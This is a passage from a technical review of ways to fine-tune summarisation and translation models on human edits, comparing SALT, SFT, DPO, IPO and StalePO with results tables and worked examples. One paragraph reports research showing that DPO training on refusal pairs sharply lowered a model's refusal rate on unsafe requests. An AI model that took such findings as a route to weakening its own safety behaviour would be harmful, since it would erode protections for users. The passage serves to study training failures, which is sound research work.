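| None after the original training | – | 36.07 | – | 48.97 |
| SFT on edited summaries | 57.77 ± 0.28 | 34.27 ± 0.21 | 61.02 ± 1.06 | 46.45 ± 0.52 |
| SALT | 58.39 ± 0.57 | 34.79 ± 0.30 | 62.13 ± 1.03 | 47.06 ± 0.47 |
| SFT with ordinary replay | 59.57 ± 0.47 | 35.55 ± 0.32 | 62.52 ± 0.98 | 48.25 ± 0.60 |
| SALT with ordinary replay | 59.60 ± 0.52 | 35.43 ± 0.23 | 62.57 ± 1.34 | 48.20 ± 0.68 |
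| SALT with SALT replay | 60.43 ± 0.61 | 36.26 ± 0.40 | 63.44 ± 0.92 | 48.69 ± 0.59 |

SALT beat SFT by 0.62 ROUGE points on the edited notes. If the two sets of runs were independent, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly 0.62 ± 0.64, which barely includes zero. The gain in concept F1 was larger but less certain, at 1.11 points with a margin of about ± 1.5.

Replay helped more than the new loss did. Adding ordinary replay to SFT raised ROUGE on the edited notes by 1.80 points, almost three times the gain from SALT, even though the added examples came from the older data. A likely reason is that 1,279 short passages are too few even for a small model, which saw each passage about six times in 1,000 training steps of eight examples each. With ordinary replay in place, switching from SFT to SALT on the edited notes added only 0.03 points. The strongest evidence for SALT is in the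 last row, where the researchers applied it to both the edits and the older data. That model beat SFT with ordinary replay by 0.86 points on the edited notes and 0.71 on the older data, and both gaps are a little larger than their combined uncertainty.

SFT on the edits made the model forget some of what it had learned, lowering its scores on the older data by 1.80 points of ROUGE and 2.52 points of concept F1. SALT without replay recovered about a quarter of each loss, and ordinary replay recovered about 70%. With SALT replay, ROUGE was 0.19 points above the original model's score and concept F1 was 0.28 points below, both within the margin of error. Yao and colleagues credit the drafts, which give the model extra training text and mistakes to learn from.

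The original model has no score on the edited notes because the editors made them from its own drafts. They changed so few tokens that those drafts would probably score far above anything else in the table. Readers can therefore use the ROUGE scores to see which way of retraining brought the model closest to the editors' text, but not whether retraining improved the notes.

### Counting repeated mistakes

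Yao and colleagues devised a measure called SAGE (System output Against the Generated and Edited sentence) to check whether a model still makes the mistakes that people corrected, which closeness to the edited summary doesn't show. It is based on the assumptions that users will tolerate some mistakes but not the same one repeatedly, and that they will be happier as the output becomes more like their edited summaries.

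SAGE compares a new summary with the old draft and its edited version. After dropping punctuation and very common words, it counts how many words of the new summary fall into each of three groups:

- words in the draft but not in the edited summary, which the editor removed
- words in the edited summary but not in the draft, which the editor added
- words in both, which the editor kept

A second version does the same with medical concepts. The results below are scaled so that SFT equals 1. Higher is better, except for removed material, where lower is better.

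| Training | Removed words | Added words | Kept words | Removed concepts | Added concepts | Kept concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on edited summaries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT, less weight on added words | 0.982 | 0.889 | 1.005 | 1.022 | 1.011 | 1.001 |
| SFT, more weight on added words | 0.992 | 1.043 | 1.022 | 1.026 | 1.080 | 1.009 |
| Training on drafts alone | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.977 | 0.894 | 0.954 | 0.981 |
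| SALT | 0.946 | 0.926 | 1.029 | 0.990 | 1.068 | 1.026 |

SALT repeated about 5% fewer of the words that editors had removed than SFT did, but only 1% fewer of the removed medical concepts, which are presumably the mistakes a clinician cares about most. It also produced 7% fewer of the words that editors had added, as one would expect if the draft's kept words compete with the additions, but 7% more of the added concepts, which suggests otherwise. Training on drafts alone reduced the repetition of removed words by 17%, but the model never saw the corrections and produced 18% fewer of the added words. Yao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for SAGE, so the smaller differences may be noise.

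The measure can also penalise correct summaries and miss errors. Suppose a new model summarises the aspirin conversation as "patient refuses daily aspirin". SAGE counts "daily" as a repeated mistake and gives no credit for "refuses", although the summary is right. If a new model writes "chest pain" again for the patient who denied it, SAGE counts no removed words, because the editor kept both words. The repeated error shows up only as the absence of what the editor added. A count that drops common words can also miss a reversed negation, because many standard lists of such words include "no" and "not".

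Yao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rank summaries from four models: the original, SFT, SALT, and SALT with SALT replay. GPT-4 was given the conversation and the reference summary for 500 examples from each dataset. It ranked SALT with replay first on the older data and SALT without replay first on the edited notes. The second result conflicts with the ROUGE scores, which were two points higher on the edited notes with replay. Two medical students ranked 25 examples from the older data and agreed with GPT-4's ranking. For privacy reasons, nobody checked its ranking on the notes that the physicians had edited.

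### Treating reference summaries as edits

Yao and colleagues also tested SALT on imitation edits, which are reference summaries treated as edited drafts. They used the original model to draft summaries of conversations that already had references, then aligned each draft with its reference.

Most of the 45.59% of tokens that the alignment marked as changed were probably not errors, and penalising them all would teach the model to avoid perfectly good wording. The researchers filtered the data in two steps:

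1. They penalised a draft token only if at least one of its neighbours had also changed. An isolated changed token counted as kept, on the grounds that it was often a punctuation mark or a plural ending.
2. They discarded any pair in which more than 60% of the draft's tokens had changed.

This removed 21.38% of the data and reduced the share of changed tokens to 19.07%, still three times the share in real edits. The first step is risky in medicine, where a single token can change the meaning of a sentence. If "60" is one token and the words around it match, the filter marks the wrong dose as kept, and the loss for the draft then raises its probability. In the aspirin example, this loss would penalise "takes one" but reward "daily".

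The researchers first used references that the model had already trained on. Another round of SFT on them lowered ROUGE-1 on clinical notes from 36.07 to 35.77. SALT gave 36.16, and training on the drafts alone gave 37.39. Yao and colleagues think the model had begun to overfit its references, so only the information about its own mistakes was new. This would be useful to anyone who has already trained on all their reference summaries, but the result comes from a single dataset, and on the edited notes, training on the drafts alone did no better than SFT.

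They then took 3,000 unseen reference summaries from each of three datasets and tested on the rest. Two of the datasets were news collections: CNN/Daily Mail, which has summaries of several sentences, and XSum, which has one-sentence summaries. For XSum they started with a model trained on CNN/Daily Mail, so that it would have to learn a new style. The table shows ROUGE-1 on the new data.

| Dataset | Original model | SFT | SALT | SALT with SALT replay |
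|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversations | 36.01 | 36.09 | 36.57 | 36.74 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 36.44 | 36.97 | 37.59 | 37.73 |
| XSum | 17.40 | 26.56 | 27.03 | 26.10 |

SALT beat SFT by about half a point on all three datasets. These gains are small, but they are encouragingly consistent and close to the gain on the physicians' edits. Forgetting was worst in the XSum experiment. After SFT on 3,000 one-sentence summaries, the model's score on CNN/Daily Mail fell from 36.24 to 26.02. With SALT, it fell only to 28.64. SALT replay raised it to 37.71 but lowered the XSum score by about one point.

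Outsiders can repeat only the news experiments, because both clinical datasets are confidential. But the news experiments use no human edits, and they score summaries by their similarity to the same sort of reference that the model trained on. Yao and colleagues say that their experiments are not enough to conclude that imitation edits can replace real ones. They suggest that using a large language model to correct the drafts might produce better imitations.

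### A larger model with someone else's mistakes

Yao and colleagues repeated the main experiment with T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters. They couldn't deploy T5-large to collect edits of its own drafts, so they trained it on clinicians' corrections to T5-small's drafts.

| Training of T5-large | ROUGE-1, edited notes | ROUGE-1, older data | Concept F1, edited notes | Concept F1, older data |
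|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after the original training | 40.48 | 37.21 | 42.22 | 47.12 |
| SFT on edited summaries | 64.28 | 36.67 | 64.90 | 48.51 |
| SALT | 63.47 | 37.10 | 64.95 | 48.66 |
| SFT with ordinary replay | 62.49 | 37.58 | 62.86 | 49.87 |
| SALT with SALT replay | 64.71 | 37.87 | 64.53 | 50.02 |

The patterns were less consistent across the two models than Yao and colleagues suggest. With the larger model, SALT scored 0.81 ROUGE points below SFT on the edited notes and tied with it on medical concepts. Ordinary replay lowered the larger model's ROUGE by 1.79 points, though it had raised the smaller model's by 1.80. SALT with SALT replay still had the highest ROUGE, but it led plain SFT by only 0.43 points and scored slightly lower on concepts. There are no confidence intervals for these runs.

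The mismatch between the drafts and the model may explain why SALT did worse. Penalizing a removed word is useful if the model would otherwise write it, and T5-large might never have made many of T5-small's mistakes. With the unlikelihood loss, such penalties should be nearly harmless, since they have little effect on words that are already improbable. If the software used the negated likelihood loss instead, the penalties would have had the strongest effect on the words T5-large was already unlikely to write. That could have harmed the model, but this is a conjecture, and testing it would require running both losses on the same drafts.

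T5-large was small even in 2023. Yao and colleagues lacked the computing resources for anything bigger, and they say they don't know which kind of human feedback would work best on large language models. The evidence for SALT on real edits is a gain of about half a ROUGE point on one small model and a better result than DPO in a side experiment on GPT-2, which is similarly small. A current model would write better drafts and make different mistakes, so neither the gain nor the loss on T5-large is a good guide to how it would perform. The mismatch between the stored edits and the model being trained is likely to recur, because whenever a company replaces its summariser, the edits it has stored are corrections of the old model's drafts.

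## What happens when an edit is treated as a preference between two summaries?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train on the edited summary as the preferred output and the draft as the rejected one. Unlike SALT, it doesn't need to align the words of the two texts first.

Preferences taken from edits may also be more reliable than those from annotators who compare two texts. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for machine translation, where Kreutzer and colleagues had earlier found that people agreed less when ranking pairs of translations than when rating single ones out of five. An annotator comparing two plausible translations has to weigh fluency against terminology, formality and faithfulness. An editor who thinks the draft could be better writes the better version herself, so we know before she writes it which of the two she will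 prefer. This assumes that her edits do improve the draft and reflect more than personal taste.

Converting edits to preference pairs discards all feedback from drafts that editors leave unchanged. The preferred and rejected texts are then identical, so the DPO loss stays at $\log 2$ whatever the model does, and the model learns nothing from the pair. In one of the two datasets that Berger and colleagues used, English software text translated into Russian, editors had left 5,263 of 9,290 translations unchanged. A clinician who signs a note without changing it has given the developer useful information, which SFT can still use.

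### Which words the loss acts on

Suppose a doctor corrects the draft "Gemfibrozil 60 mg twice daily" to "Gemfibrozil 600 mg twice daily", and each word is one token. The DPO loss depends on the margin $\Delta(x,y_w) - \Delta(x,y_l)$, which is how much training has raised the log-probability of the edited summary relative to the draft. The margin is a sum over token positions. The table shows invented probabilities before and after some training.

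| Word | Probability in edited summary | Probability in draft | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemfibrozil | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0 |
| 600 / 60 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.45 | 0.69 |
| mg | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.17 |
| twice | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.13 |
| daily | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.11 |

The margin is 1.10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.64.

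"Gemfibrozil" contributes nothing to the DPO loss because the model predicts it from the same source and the same (empty) preceding text in both summaries. Its probability fell from 0.50 to 0.40 without changing the loss. The same is true of every word before the first edit, so DPO neither penalises these words nor keeps their probabilities from falling.

The words after the dose don't cancel, although the editor didn't change them either. In one summary "mg" follows "Gemfibrozil 600" and in the other it follows "Gemfibrozil 60", so the model makes two separate predictions. Training can widen the margin by making "mg" more likely after the right dose and less likely after the wrong one. In this example, 37% of the margin comes from the three words after the dose.

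Yao and colleagues found that DPO did worse than SALT on clinicians' edits, and they suggest that this is because DPO penalises the entire rejected summary, most of which the editor had accepted. The example shows that this explanation is only partly right. DPO doesn't penalise the words before the first change. It does penalise the words after it, but it also rewards the same words in the edited summary. Since the two contexts differ by a single number, a model will usually represent them in similar ways, so the two effects should largely cancel. The remaining effect is to make "mg" less likely after the wrong dose, which doesn't help the model choose the right dose.

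How much effort is wasted this way depends on where the edit falls. If the doctor changes only the last word, the terms for all the earlier words cancel and DPO trains only on that one word choice, but if she changes the first word, nothing cancels.

DPO also avoids the conflict that arises in SALT when an edit only adds words. When an editor changes "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain.", DPO makes "Denies" more likely relative to "chest" as the first word, which is the correction the editor made. When the editor adds a dose to "Fish oil.", the shared words cancel, and DPO makes continuing to the dose more likely relative to ending the entry.

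### How both summaries can become less likely

DPO controls only the margin, and the margin can grow while both texts lose probability. Suppose training lowers "600" from 0.20 to 0.10 and "60" from 0.60 to 0.10, and changes no probabilities elsewhere in the summary. The margin is $\log 3$, or 1.10, so the loss is the same as in the table above. But the model is now half as likely to write the correct dose as before. The combined probability of all other tokens has risen from 0.20 to 0.80, and those tokens could include "6" and "6000".

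In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, where the probability of the preferred texts falls along with the training loss. They consider it benign if the probability moves to texts that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Other researchers had already noticed the effect and attributed it to factors such as limited model capacity or the number of training examples. Razin and colleagues reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to a statement. At the lowest point in training, the probability of "No" had dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and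 "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary and computes a hidden embedding, also a vector, for the text so far. A token's raw score is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 0.4) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (−0.2, −0.4). Adding it to the hidden embedding changes the score of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −0.4 and "Yes" by +0.2. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. The subtraction removes most of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the little that remains can point away from both of them.

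For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

Here $S_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred text, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected text. Their analysis predicts more displacement for pairs with higher scores. To test this, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs of chatbot answers, with the groups taken from different parts of the score's range. The preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores.

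Edit distance did not predict displacement in the same test, although *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause it. Edit pairs have very small edit distances, but the test does not settle the question for edited summaries. The closest pairs in a collection of chatbot answers are probably much further apart than a clinical draft and its correction.

The formula suggests which edits carry the most risk. It can be rewritten as $\langle S_w, S_l - S_w \rangle$, which is close to zero when the two texts are nearly identical. In current models, hidden embeddings from different answers almost always have positive inner products. So if an editor deletes a sentence, the draft has extra terms in its sum and the score tends to be positive. If she adds one, the score tends to be negative. Razin and colleagues saw this link between length and the score in their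 chatbot data. If it carries over to summaries, deleting an unsupported claim is a riskier edit to turn into a preference than adding a missing fact. This is an inference from the formula and needs to be tested in an experiment on real edits.

Displacement can do serious damage. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own answers. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and the training cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. But DPO has made many models better at following instructions, so the researchers think displacement is often benign when that is the goal of training.

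One remedy is to filter the training pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose. Filtering that strictly would leave 64 of the 1,279 edited passages that Yao and colleagues trained on. Another remedy, which keeps all the pairs, is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred text. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive is a method of this kind. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did.

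### Fine-tuning on the edited text first

Berger and colleagues tested SFT and preference training, separately and together, on real post-edits. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, on 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian translations of Wikipedia text. The drafts came from professional translation systems, not from Tower-Base.

In place of DPO they used a related loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO):

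$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta(x,y_w) - \Delta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so when the same text is always preferred, as in an edit pair, nothing in the loss limits the margin. IPO instead sets a fixed target for the margin, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$, so the odds of the edited text over the draft must grow about 148-fold. Berger and colleagues point out that a fixed target may not suit edits, because when two texts share a long opening, the few remaining words have to produce the whole margin.

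The table gives scores from XCOMET-XL, a model that rates translations and was used here without a reference. It also gives the share of edited test pairs in which the trained model gave the post-edit a higher average log-probability than the draft.

| Training of Tower-Base | XCOMET, German | Post-edit more likely, German | XCOMET, Russian | Post-edit more likely, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
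| None | 94.33 | 57.8% | 85.50 | 59.5% |
| SFT on post-edits | 95.63 | 61.7% | 95.29 | 57.2% |
| IPO | 95.87 | 68.3% | 89.65 | 62.3% |
| SFT, then IPO | 95.87 | 69.9% | 95.62 | 63.0% |
| SFT, then IPO with an SFT term | 95.91 | 69.3% | 95.85 | 68.4% |

SFT made the post-edits more likely, but also the drafts, which the model never saw in training. In Russian the drafts gained more than the post-edits did. IPO on its own lowered the probability of both texts, as the theory of displacement predicts. It also didn't fix the untrained model's main fault in Russian, which was that it often translated its instructions and ignored the source. Preference training only changes how texts rank relative to each other, so if both have a very low probability, the model may write neither.

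SFT followed by preference training gave the best results. In German, this order made the post-edits more probable than they were before training, while the drafts did not become more probable. It beat SFT alone by only 0.28 points in German and 0.56 in Russian. Berger and colleagues used XCOMET-XL to decide when to stop training, which could inflate the models' scores on that measure, but starting with SFT also scored better on MetricX, a separate scoring model. They did not ask people to judge the translations.

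### DPO and SALT on clinical summaries

Yao and colleagues compared DPO with SALT on their clinicians' edits, trying two values of $\beta$. They used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 because the DPO software available to them did not support T5.

| Training of GPT-2 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on edited summaries | 0.381 | 0.203 | 0.371 | 0.292 | 0.368 |
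| SALT | 0.394 | 0.215 | 0.383 | 0.320 | 0.591 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.379 | 0.210 | 0.369 | 0.301 | 0.484 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.372 | 0.191 | 0.361 | 0.291 | 0.532 |

ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, and METEOR is another measure of overlap. SALT scored highest on every measure. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO scored higher than SFT on ROUGE-2 and METEOR and slightly lower on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. With $\beta = 0.5$, it scored lower than SFT on all four. Yao and colleagues conclude that DPO was better than SFT, which these results support only in part. They report no confidence intervals, and some of the gaps are only 0.002.

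Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which training raised the probability of the edited summary more than that of the draft. DPO trains for this directly but scored only about 0.5, while SALT, which does not, scored higher. Unedited passages may have lowered the figures, since they count as failures when neither text can gain more than the other. But SALT was tested on the same passages, so DPO had evidently learned little about new pairs. SALT's loss also includes SFT on the edited summary, while the DPO loss has no term that keeps that summary's probability high. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that DPO after SFT on the same edits would have been a stronger baseline.

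A larger comparison used edits that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in place of clinicians. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, worked with hospital notes and the discharge instructions that go with them. They produced edit pairs in two directions:

- From good to bad, a GPT model received a human-written reference summary and damaged it. The reference became the preferred text.
- From bad to good, a GPT model received a draft from a smaller model and tried to correct it. The corrected version became the preferred text.

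In both directions, the GPT model first listed instructions to add or omit particular facts and then followed them. The researchers trained GPT-2 (this time with 1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (with 7 billion) on 5,000 notes and tested them on 128. The results below are for good-to-bad edits by GPT-4. Two medical students compared 50 summaries from each model with those of its SFT baseline, looking for missing or incorrect information that could lead to treatment errors.

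| Model and training | ROUGE-L | Medical-concept F1 | Students preferred it to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SFT | 34.51 | 31.83 | – |
| GPT-2, DPO | 37.35 | 34.76 | 78% |
| GPT-2, SALT | 38.55 | 36.47 | 72% |
| Llama 2, SFT | 38.03 | 35.47 | – |
| Llama 2, DPO | 40.47 | 36.82 | 60% |
| Llama 2, SALT | 40.50 | 37.51 | 74% |

Both methods beat SFT, and SALT had the higher automatic scores. The students' ratings don't show which of the two is better. With 50 summaries, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so even the 60% for DPO on Llama 2 could be due to chance.

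The size of the edits seems to matter more. GPT-4 changed relatively little, and its damaged summaries had a ROUGE-1 of 0.86 with the originals, while GPT-3.5 rewrote whole sentences and its summaries scored 0.55. With GPT-3.5's edits, SALT on GPT-2 won 44% of comparisons against SFT, while DPO won 62%. Heavy rewriting disrupts the alignment between summaries that SALT depends on, whereas DPO doesn't use alignment. DPO may therefore be the safer choice when editors rewrite passages, and SALT when they correct a few words, though this rests on one set of small experiments.

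The bad-to-good direction is closer to what a clinician does with a draft, and here the data were much worse. A doctor and two medical students examined ten examples. They preferred GPT-4's corrected summary to the original draft only 27% of the time, so by their judgement most of the preference labels were wrong. GPT-4 was especially poor at finding things to remove. The annotators thought that 52% of its instructions to add something improved factual accuracy, compared with 12% of its instructions to omit something. Such judgements are uncertain. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) reported a kappa of only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement, between annotators who labelled the damaging instructions in an earlier version of the project, *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*.

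Despite the poor labels, GPT-2 improved when it trained on the corrected drafts, and the students preferred the DPO version to the SFT version 72% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the annotators' judgment, unless the ten examples were unrepresentative of the data. Llama 2 did much worse than its SFT baseline. Mishra and colleagues suspect that corrections to a weaker model's drafts were too simple to help a stronger model.

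### Pairs from highlighted passages

An editor usually changes several things at once, and a single preference label doesn't distinguish between them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) split the revision into steps. Their task was to answer demanding questions using a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. They did not test summarisation, but their answers also had to draw on a source.

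Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave reasons for each. The same model then rewrote the answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. If an annotator disliked three passages, this produced a chain of four versions, $a^0$ to $a^3$, and three preference pairs, each favouring a version over the one before it. The researchers collected 277 chains with 1,303 steps.

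They trained the model on different kinds of pairs and had four people make 263 comparisons between the resulting answers. The Elo score summarises the wins and losses in these comparisons, as it does in chess.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 |
| SFT on final rewrites | – | 1377 |
| Ordinary ranking of two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
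| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Adjacent versions, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Adjacent versions, all steps | 1,303 | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, stepwise pairs' lead over ordinary ranking corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, so the human judgments alone are barely enough to establish it, but an automatic judge based on GPT-4 found a clear lead in 2,898 comparisons. Stepwise pairs led full rewrites by only 22 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing a revised answer with the original, and little from dividing the revision into steps.

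SFT on the final rewrites did not improve the model, but preference training on the same rewrites, paired with the original answers, raised its score by more than 200 points. The preference runs on rewrites started from the SFT model, so this is again a result for SFT followed by preference training. There were only 277 rewrites, so SFT might still help with a larger collection.

Highlighting added little work, as annotators took 455 seconds to compare two answers and highlight passages, against 419 seconds to compare them alone. They agreed only moderately on which answer was better and hardly at all on which exact passages to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute this to annotators picking different faults rather than disagreeing about the same ones.

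DPO was unreliable on the stepwise pairs, and training sometimes collapsed completely. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses, including DPO-Positive, and based on validation data, chose APO-down for every kind of rewritten pair. They also question whether each step is an improvement, because a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose, which makes it worse than the original.

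### Edits that the model has outgrown

APO-down, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced, makes deliberate use of the effect that DPO-Positive is meant to prevent. Write $r_w$ for $\beta\Delta(x,y_w)$ and $r_l$ for $\beta\Delta(x,y_l)$. The loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The first term falls as the preferred text becomes less likely, and the second falls as the margin between the preferred and rejected texts widens. Together they train the model to make both texts less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected one. This makes sense when the model can already write something better than either.

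Edited versions of an older model's drafts can be worse than what a newer model writes unaided. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Amazon, where translators had corrected the output of earlier translation systems. The corrected texts were generally worse than the unaided output of a new model, GPT-OSS 120B, because the translators had kept the old systems' wording wherever it was acceptable. But the corrections still showed what the company's style guide required, which the new model often got wrong.

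The loss combines three parts. The first is APO-down. The second is an anchor, $\max(0, -\Delta(x,y_b))$, which penalises the model if the new model's own translation, $y_b$, becomes less likely than it was before training. The third limits how far the model's predictions can move at each token, so that the probability taken from the two old texts does not all end up on a few tokens.

The researchers trained on 24,000 English-to-Hindi corrections, which they filtered for changes of style and punctuation. They measured how many translations passed all seven quality checks by another language model. The figures are changes in percentage points from the untrained model.

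| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | Passed all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| APO-down | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| APO-down with anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

DPO did not improve results with these edits. Professional translators checked StalePO's output on 2,000 segments and found a similar overall gain of 13.8 points. The first two of the three parts alone produced half the improvement, although Dhaipule and colleagues describe all three as necessary. On 10,000 unfiltered corrections to English-to-Turkish translations, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2.

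Whether to raise or lower the probability of an edited text thus depends on what the current model would write in its place. A clinician's correction of yesterday's draft is probably better than the model's next attempt, so its probability should rise. A correction of a much weaker model's draft might be worse than that attempt, in which case the model should learn only from the difference between the draft and the correction. StalePO did this and improved style, but accuracy, which covers additions, omissions and mistranslations, fell by 5.4 points in the automatic checks and 3.5 in the translators' own. A hospital would be unlikely to accept less accurate clinical notes in exchange for better style.

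## Is an edit best used as a target, a preference or a cost?

StalePO assumes that a translator's correction is better than the old draft but may not be good enough to copy. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) builds a theory of learning on much the same assumption. In coactive learning, a system gives the user an answer and the user returns one that is somewhat better, though usually not the best possible. The user doesn't have to score the system's answer. Someone who corrects part of a machine translation gives this kind of feedback. So does someone who skips the first search result and clicks the second and fourth, because the clicks imply a better order for the list.

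### Learning from partial improvements

Let $U(x,y)$ be the value to the user of answer $y$ to request $x$. The system never observes this value. If $y'$ is the user's improved answer and $y^*$ is the best possible one, the feedback is α-informative when

$$U(x,y') - U(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,[U(x,y^*) - U(x,y)] - \xi$$

Here $\alpha$, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user makes. The slack $\xi$ is zero when she achieves at least that share, and positive when she falls short or makes the answer worse. Suppose a draft note is worth 4 to a doctor and the best possible note is worth 10. If her edit raises the value to 7, she has made half the possible improvement, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. If she makes one small fix that raises it only to 4.6, $\alpha$ is 0.1.

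The learning algorithm, called the preference perceptron, describes each answer by a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$ and scores it by a weighted sum of them. It shows the user the answer with the highest score. After the user responds in round $t$, it changes the weights $w$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,y'_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$$

Features that the user added gain weight, and features that she removed lose weight. Features that both answers share cancel out, as the words before the first change do in DPO.

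Shivaswamy and Joachims measure success by regret, the difference in value between the best answer and the one the system gave. If the user's values really are a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w_*$, the average regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ is the greatest length that a feature vector can have. The proof is short. The system showed the answer that scored highest, so the user's version can't have scored higher, and this keeps $w$ from growing quickly. After $T$ rounds its length is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$. Meanwhile, each update raises the inner product of $w$ and $w_*$ by exactly the value that the user's correction added. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so all the corrections together add at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$ in value. This total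 grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which means that the user finds less and less to improve. Since each correction makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the regret (apart from slack), dividing by $\alpha$ gives the bound.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound is ten times as large as with $\alpha = 1$. Because it shrinks only with the square root of $T$, the system needs 100 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Shivaswamy and Joachims compared these two values of $\alpha$ on a web-search dataset with a simulated user. Regret was higher with the weaker feedback, but by much less than a factor of ten. The simulated user went down the list until it had five links that met the requirement, and those links were often better than required. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, the simulated user always returned the worst film that still met the requirement, and regret fell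 much faster with stronger feedback.

More data doesn't reduce the slack term if users regularly make answers worse. To see how often this happens, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students searching with Google. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list and had other people judge the relevance of the results. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, it was the same as the old one. These were real users, but a click takes less thought than a correction to a medical note, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how often edits do harm.

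*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to language models, where preferences aren't a simple weighted sum. Its regret bound replaces the perceptron's term with the total error of whatever method learns from the preferences, and still divides by $\alpha$. Its algorithm samples several responses from the model and shows the user the one whose probability training has raised most. The user's edit then becomes a DPO pair, and the model updates after each batch, typically of 64 pairs.

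They report that this learned faster than ordinary RLHF comparisons on three benchmarks, including one where a 7-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and even when the feedback was weak or noisy. This is probably because the user supplies one of the two texts. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) point out this difference from ordinary comparisons in *Coactive Learning*. If the model almost never writes the correct dose, labellers comparing its summaries may never see it, but an editor can type it in.

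### Three signals from one edit pair

Coactive learning turns every correction into a preference. Misra and colleagues compare this theoretically with using the edited summary as a target for SFT and with using the edit cost as a penalty in reinforcement learning. In the penalty approach, a second model learns to predict the edit cost from the source and the draft, and the summariser then learns to write drafts with a low predicted cost.

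The table shows what a model would learn in each case from the gemfibrozil note and from a draft the doctor signed without changes.

| Use of the edit pair | 60 mg changed to 600 mg | Draft left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Write "600 mg" | Write the same draft again |
| Preference | Prefer "600 mg" to "60 mg" | Nothing |
| Cost | This draft needed one edit | This draft needed none |

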